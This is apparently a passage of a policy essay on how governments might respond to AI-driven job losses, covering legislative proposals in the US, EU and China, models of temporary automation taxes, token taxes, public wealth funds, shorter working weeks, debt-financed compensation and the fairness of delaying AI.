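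Subsidies without training have a weaker record. *China on AI Job Loss*, by Stephen G., describes research that linked government subsidies in China to higher employment while firms received them, but the gains reversed a year later. One Chinese employee wrote online that his company had to hire hundreds of unneeded graduates each year, and that most were gone within a year. Even a temporary job can give a beginner useful experience, but a firm may use the subsidy for someone it would have hired anyway. Paying part of the subsidy only after a worker has stayed for, say, two years would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

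### What governments have done about AI

In late 2026, the US Congress was still debating many proposals to help workers displaced by AI. On October 23, Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, about twice its level in November (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). AI could ruin several occupations without bringing the national rate near 8.5%, so a trigger tied to conditions in particular occupations would respond sooner.

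Senator Mark Kelly's bill focuses more on training. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say it would make the AI industry pay for job training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a credential. The paid work is the part most likely to help entrants. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another bill, which would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. These public jobs would still be available if private employers stopped hiring, which is an advantage over retraining and wage insurance.

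CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described the safety-net proposals as still under consideration in late October. Democrats are in the minority in the Senate, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The parties agree more on measuring the problem. In July a Republican and a Democratic senator called for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

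The European Union has a fund that helps pay for retraining and job-search support after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. It normally requires at least 200 workers to have lost their jobs, so it would not help if firms simply stopped hiring beginners.

China has gone further in restricting dismissals. In December 2025, labour authorities in Beijing publicized an arbitration case in which a technology company had dismissed an employee because AI could do the job. The company argued that the contract could no longer stand because circumstances had changed so much. The arbitrator replied that adopting AI was the company's own choice, unlike a natural disaster or a change in government policy, and awarded the employee ¥791,815, or about $114,000. The authorities said that employers should first consider retraining, a transfer or a change to the contract.

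Arbitrators elsewhere may follow the case, but Stephen G. doubts it will protect many people. Enforcement of Chinese labour law is weak, and companies can cut jobs without dismissals by using short contracts or not replacing people who leave. Many workers avoid arbitration because they fear it will hurt their chances of finding another job. The ruling also doesn't protect people who have not yet been hired, and if dismissals become expensive, firms may hire fewer people. That would shift more of the loss from current employees to people entering the workforce.

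In January 2026 China's labour ministry said it would issue a policy document on AI and employment, with support for key industries, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Other Chinese proposals include special unemployment insurance for AI layoffs, a 6-to-12-month delay before such layoffs take effect, and a rule against replacing more than 30% of the workers in a position. A delay would give people time to look for work while still being paid, but it would not create jobs.

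Between 2016 and 2020, China's central government set aside ¥100 billion for about 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or roughly ¥77,000 each, and expected local governments to contribute a similar amount. In the mining city of Wuhai, the money paid for early retirement and severance while officials attracted chemical plants, which employed more people than coal by 2020. Repeating this for workers displaced by AI would be harder, because many local governments are now deep in debt and nobody knows which industries would provide new jobs, as the chemical plants did in Wuhai.

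## Changing the pace of AI and sharing its gains

Retraining, wage insurance and cash help people who have already lost work. Governments could also try to prevent some of the losses by slowing the spread of AI or encouraging kinds of AI that make workers more valuable. They could take a larger share of the gains, too, and use it to compensate the losers. But slowing AI would make later generations wait longer for its benefits.

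### The case for a temporary tax

An automation tax is a tax on buying or using machines or software that replace labour. Economists usually oppose taxing what firms use in production because it reduces total output. They would rather let output grow and then compensate the losers. But it is hard to compensate the right people, because a tax office can see that someone's income is low without knowing whether automation is the reason.

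*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models people who choose routine or non-routine work before they start and can never switch. If the government supports everyone on a routine worker's income, highly paid people can work just a few hours a week to earn that income and claim the support too. A tax on robots raises routine pay and lowers non-routine pay, so fewer people are tempted to do this and the government can offer more generous support. This argument for the tax no longer applies once the existing routine workers retire, because young people can still choose other work and generous support for routine workers would discourage them from doing so.

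Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for slowing automation even if reducing inequality is not a goal. Suppose automating a job now costs the displaced worker $10,000 over a few lean years but brings them $15,000 later. A worker who could borrow $10,000 and repay $13,000 would come out $2,000 ahead. But banks seldom lend to people without jobs, so the worker has to cut back on rent and food, and might reasonably prefer a slower change. Firms do not consider this hardship when deciding how fast to automate.

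*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) starts from the slow movement of workers between occupations. It estimates that only 2.7% of American workers in automated routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year, and that these workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. A temporary tax on automation supports their wages while they look for other work. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) instead starts from measurements of how robots have changed pay at different income levels, and calculates how large a tax those changes would justify.

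The taxes that these studies recommend are all fairly small:

| Reason for the tax | Best tax on the price of a robot or machine | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Existing workers cannot change occupation | 5.1% in the first decade, 2.2% in the second, 0.6% in the third | 30 years |
| Displaced workers cannot borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% after ten years | Near zero by year 25 |
| Workers change occupation slowly | 7.5% to 10% in the first decade | Down to 1% after 35 years at the earliest |
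| Robots widen pay gaps | 1% to 3.7% | No fixed end, but may shrink as robots spread |

*Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) describes the published version of Costinot and Werning's paper, which is the source of the last range. Income taxes already narrow pay gaps, so a robot tax is justified only if it narrows them further. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered American wages by only about 0.4%, and each additional robot has less effect once there are many. The best tax rate could therefore fall even as inequality grows.

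The benefits are also modest, except for the workers at risk. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the tax is worth 0.21% of consumption to society. Existing routine workers gain up to 2.2%, and existing non-routine workers lose about as much. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation slows, taking 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its eventual level. Displaced workers gain 0.80%, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Giving the displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker, and far more in total than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

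These numbers describe robots and routine jobs and may not apply to AI. Using AI for a task becomes worthwhile when it costs less than having a person do the work. If the price of AI falls by 2% a year, a 5% tax delays that moment by almost two and a half years. If the price halves every year, the same tax delays it by less than a month, and a five-year delay would require a tax of 3,100%. A government that wanted to slow AI substantially would probably need direct limits, like the cap on automation that maximizes wage growth in Korinek and Suh's model.

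The case also depends on who is losing, and is strongest for experienced workers who cannot retrain. So far, though, AI seems to have affected mainly people looking for a first job, many of whom can still change direction. A graduate who has just spent four years and a lot of money on a degree is somewhere in between.

### What a slower pace would cost

A small tax on machines costs society less than an equal slowdown in technical progress. Suppose a machine can do an hour's work for $15, so a worker who competes with it can earn no more than $15 an hour. A 10% tax raises both the price of an hour of the machine's work and the worker's hourly wage to $16.50. The government collects the extra $1.50 and can give it to somebody. If the machine cost $16.50 an hour to build and run because the technology was worse, the worker would earn the same wage, but the extra $1.50 would be used up building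 and running it. This is why Lehr and Restrepo recommend a tax but find no gain from slower technical progress. An earlier version of Costinot and Werning's paper also concludes that technical progress is always welcome, even when a government has limited ways to redistribute the gains.

How fast a change should happen depends on the gains lost by waiting and on how quickly people can move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo apply their method to Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. They calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. The fast cut would have been right only if about 20% of workers in the industries it hurt could leave them each year, and the actual figure was about 3%.

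Delaying AI could do harm that economic output doesn't measure. If AI led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 100,000 more deaths, and no later payment could make up for them. A tax on all computing would slow medical research directly. A tax only on software that replaces office staff would not necessarily do so, but it could reduce the income that AI companies use to develop models for both office work and medicine.

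Another objection is that countries compete for capital. 白, 朱 and 罗 (2026) argue in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, a Chinese journal article on AI's ability to learn and on working hours, that capital would leave any country that taxed AI on its own, so no country will do it unless all do. That conclusion is too strong, because South Korea has reduced its tax credits for automation and Nevada taxes self-driving vehicles, as Beraja and Zorzi note. But these are small measures, and a country that imposed a large tax or a strict limit would have more to lose. A tax on the use of AI is safer than one on its development, because a hospital or a shop, unlike a software exporter, cannot easily serve its customers from abroad.

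### Encouraging AI that raises the value of work

Governments could try to change what AI does instead of slowing it. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that, when compensating losers is costly or incomplete, governments should steer innovation towards technologies that increase the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson want the same, and stress that wages depend on how much an additional worker adds. A program that lets one clerk do the paperwork of ten raises output per clerk, but the employer has little use for a second clerk. A program that helps nurses diagnose common illnesses makes it worth hiring more nurses, as long as patients are waiting.

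Governments could use research grants, public purchasing and taxes to favour the second kind. The tax system is the easiest place to start, because officials can remove an existing advantage for machines without having to predict anything. According to estimates that Rebelo and colleagues cite, the effective American tax rate on income from equipment and software fell from about 10% to 5% after a 2017 reform. Wages generally face much higher rates.

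Going further would require officials to know which technologies will help workers, and the same invention can help some workers and hurt others. Spinning machines ruined hand spinners but enriched handloom weavers for a time, so an official who asked weavers about mechanization in 1790 would have heard good things about it. AI programs also change quickly, and one that assists a junior accountant this year may do the accountant's whole job in its next version.

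白 and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. They begin with a standard model in which machines take over some tasks while people get new ones. If both happen at the same rate, the change in wages is

growth in wages = *s* × (ln *a*ₙ − ln *a*ₒ)

where *s* is the share of tasks that change. *a*ₙ is people's productivity in the new tasks divided by that of machines in the old tasks that disappear, and *a*ₒ is people's productivity divided by that of machines in the tasks that machines are taking over. If 2% of tasks change, *a*ₙ is 3 and *a*ₒ is 1, wages rise by 2.2%. But if AI learns new tasks as fast as people do, *a*ₙ also falls to 1 and wages do not rise at all. Their example is the job of spotting essays written by ChatGPT, which AI can soon do better than people.

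The article assumes, without testing, that AI learns this fast. Encouraging new tasks for people could raise wages for decades if that assumption is wrong, but would at best delay workers' losses if it is right.

### Taxing AI

Some of the proposed taxes are meant mainly to raise money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including taxes on data centres, chips, personal data, AI companies' revenue, and employers who automate. Ramzanali argues for taxing AI now because the industry benefits from tax breaks and contributes little revenue, and because job losses would shrink the tax base further.

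The economists Korinek and Lockwood have analysed that last problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give their formula for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

maximum revenue = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable income from work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 1 and labour receives 60% of income, the maximum is 37.5% of output. If labour's share falls to 30%, the maximum is 23%, and at 10% it is 9%. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, which capital owners also pay when they spend, while people still account for most consumption. If AI systems eventually consumed much of the economy's output, governments would need to tax AI capital.

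Total revenue need not fall, however. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation raises output enough to increase tax receipts, so they reject Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax is needed to replace lost taxes on wages. Whether revenue falls depends on how effectively the government taxes profits and spending.

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on what AI companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. The companies that run the data centres would check the number of tokens, because an AI company could misreport it. AI that people run on their own computers would be harder to tax.

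They would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, so as not to discourage investment. That is sensible for a consumption tax, but a firm that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. The token tax would therefore raise money from AI without doing much to protect jobs.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the tax needed to keep displaced workers at their old living standard first rises and then falls, because the economy eventually grows so much that a small share of other people's income is enough. Giving everyone an equal share of the gains would require a tax that keeps rising. If one company controlled AI, its profits would at first be too small to cover the displaced workers' losses, so the government would also have to tax the engineers and other workers whose pay AI raises.

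Legislators have found it hard to decide what to tax. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The columnist Leahey (2026) objects that Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act taxes "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. A photograph can contain a hundred times as much data as a contract, although using AI to review the contract is more likely to replace a lawyer's work. Other Democrats prefer an excise tax on tokens or on the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

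### Public ownership and dividends

A government that owned shares in AI companies would receive part of their profits without measuring automation. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to acquire such shares through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A national fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to the public and spend money on needs such as housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Like the bills on job loss, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends.

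Some AI companies support milder versions. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper that recommended a public wealth fund with payments to citizens. Fortune (2026) reports that it also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and taxes "related to automated labor". The paper's recommendations are not binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Jackson and Kanik note that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that sharing the gains will involve "taxes on people like me".

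The payments would be small unless AI companies became much more valuable. A fund that held $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4% annually could give each of about 340 million Americans $118 a year. To pay everyone the $1,000 a month that recipients got in the cash trial, the fund would need about $102 trillion.

A fund could also own the wrong companies. If competition made AI cheap, most of the gains might go to the firms that use it and to their customers, and shares in AI developers might be worth little. A fund that owned part of every large company would avoid this problem. Taxing one industry's stock could also frighten investors, who would have to guess whether a "one-time" tax would be repeated.

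Workers may prefer to tax capital more broadly. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, by Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, presents a model in which a majority of voters who work for a living would tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run to fund a partial basic income.

### Shorter working hours

If AI reduces the amount of work available, people could share what is left. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and employers then need only 3,600 hours instead of 4,000. Employers could dismiss ten people, or everyone could work 36 hours. 白 and colleagues favour a shorter legal working week to share work in this way.

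Employers might respond to a shorter week by paying overtime instead of hiring. If a firm still wants 40 hours from each worker, a 36-hour limit with overtime at one and a half times a $20 wage adds $40 per worker each week. Hiring more people avoids that expense but adds costs for recruitment, training and insurance. One new employee working 36 hours replaces the overtime of nine workers, so hiring is cheaper only if those added costs are less than $360 a week per new employee. 白 and colleagues therefore want the shorter week to come with higher overtime rates and lower hiring costs.

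They also want hourly pay to rise so that workers' incomes do not fall. Keeping weekly pay the same after a cut from 40 to 36 hours makes each hour of work 11% more expensive. They count this as an advantage because it encourages firms to develop more AI, but it also gives firms a reason to employ fewer people. The article cites a planned trial of a 32-hour week in Spain and about 70 British companies that adopted a four-day week without cutting pay, but firms that volunteer are probably those for which shorter hours cost least. OpenAI's paper also proposed a four-day week at full pay, Fortune reports. Shorter hours would help more if demand for labour fell gradually across many jobs than if one occupation disappeared, because an occupation that disappears leaves no hours to share.

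### Sending the bill to richer taxpayers

If AI makes later generations much richer, a government could borrow to compensate the first generation and let later taxpayers repay the debt. Take an invented country with an output of £100 billion a year. For ten years it borrows £5 billion a year at 3% interest, after inflation, and gives the money to people who have lost pay or work. By the end it owes £57 billion, which it repays over the next thirty years at £2.9 billion a year. How much that hurts depends on what happens to the economy:

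| | First repayment, as a share of taxable income | Last repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows by 4% a year and the government can tax all of it | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Output grows by only 0.5% a year | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Output grows by 4%, but the government can tax only wages, which stay at £60 billion | 4.9% | 4.9% |

In the first case, output is almost five times as large when the government makes its last payment. Taxpayers give up a small part of a gain they would not have had without the transition, and the people who lost from it receive compensation while they are still alive. Jackson and Kanik point out that AI profits may be too small at the start to pay for compensation, and borrowing would also solve that problem.

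The plan fails without growth. In the second row, later taxpayers pay for a transition that has hardly made them richer. This is a real possibility, since British output per worker grew almost as slowly as that during Engels' pause.

The plan also fails if the government cannot tax the gains. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries. In the third row, the owners of AI keep the gains while workers, whose pay has not risen, repay the debt. A government should therefore find a way to tax the gains before it borrows much against them.

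Another risk is that fast growth may raise interest rates by making investment more profitable. At 6% interest, the first repayment in the fast-growth case would be 3.1% of output instead of 1.9%. That would still be affordable, but lenders might refuse a government that already had large debts. Borrowing more gradually, and only as growth appeared, would be safer but would help fewer people in the first years.

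### How much delay is fair?

Where compensation is impossible, a slower transition may be the only way to protect people living now, but it delays the benefits of AI for later generations. How much delay those generations should accept depends partly on how much more a loss matters to someone poor than to someone rich.

Suppose a delay would prevent real pay from falling from £60 to £50 but would cost later workers 1% of their income. If the value of an income of *x* pounds is log *x*, the £10 loss counts as much as the 1% losses of 18 later workers, whatever they earn. If the value is −1/*x*², which gives more weight to the poor, the £10 loss counts as much as the 1% losses of 87 later workers who earn £120. Even then, there could be far more than 87 later workers for each person the delay protects.

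The harm from a delay therefore depends heavily on whether the economy later catches up. If a tax slows the spread of existing software and the economy catches up after twenty or thirty years, only a few cohorts lose. If research slows and the economy never catches up, every later generation would be worse off, and their combined loss could outweigh almost any benefit to the first generation.

Some people reject this kind of arithmetic because they think it is wrong to ruin an identifiable group for the benefit of others who will be richer anyway, particularly without the group's consent. Handloom weavers had no vote, and knowing that their great-grandchildren would live better would have been little comfort to them. Others reply that later generations cannot vote on delaying a technology either. They add that people have benefited all their lives from earlier inventions that put others out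 of work, which makes it harder for them to claim a right to stop the next one.

Delay can also harm people in the first generation. Someone with an incurable illness may need a discovery next year more than a bookkeeper needs to keep the same job. But sudden economic upheaval can coincide with many deaths among working-age people, as it did in the Russian mortality crisis, although the causes of that crisis remain disputed. A policy that considered only jobs or only medical progress would overlook some of the people whose lives are at risk.

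Delay is easiest to defend when it lasts a few years, applies to software that replaces many people for a small saving, and protects workers whom the government has no reliable way to pay. It is much harder to defend for medical research, or where money could compensate the losers just as well.
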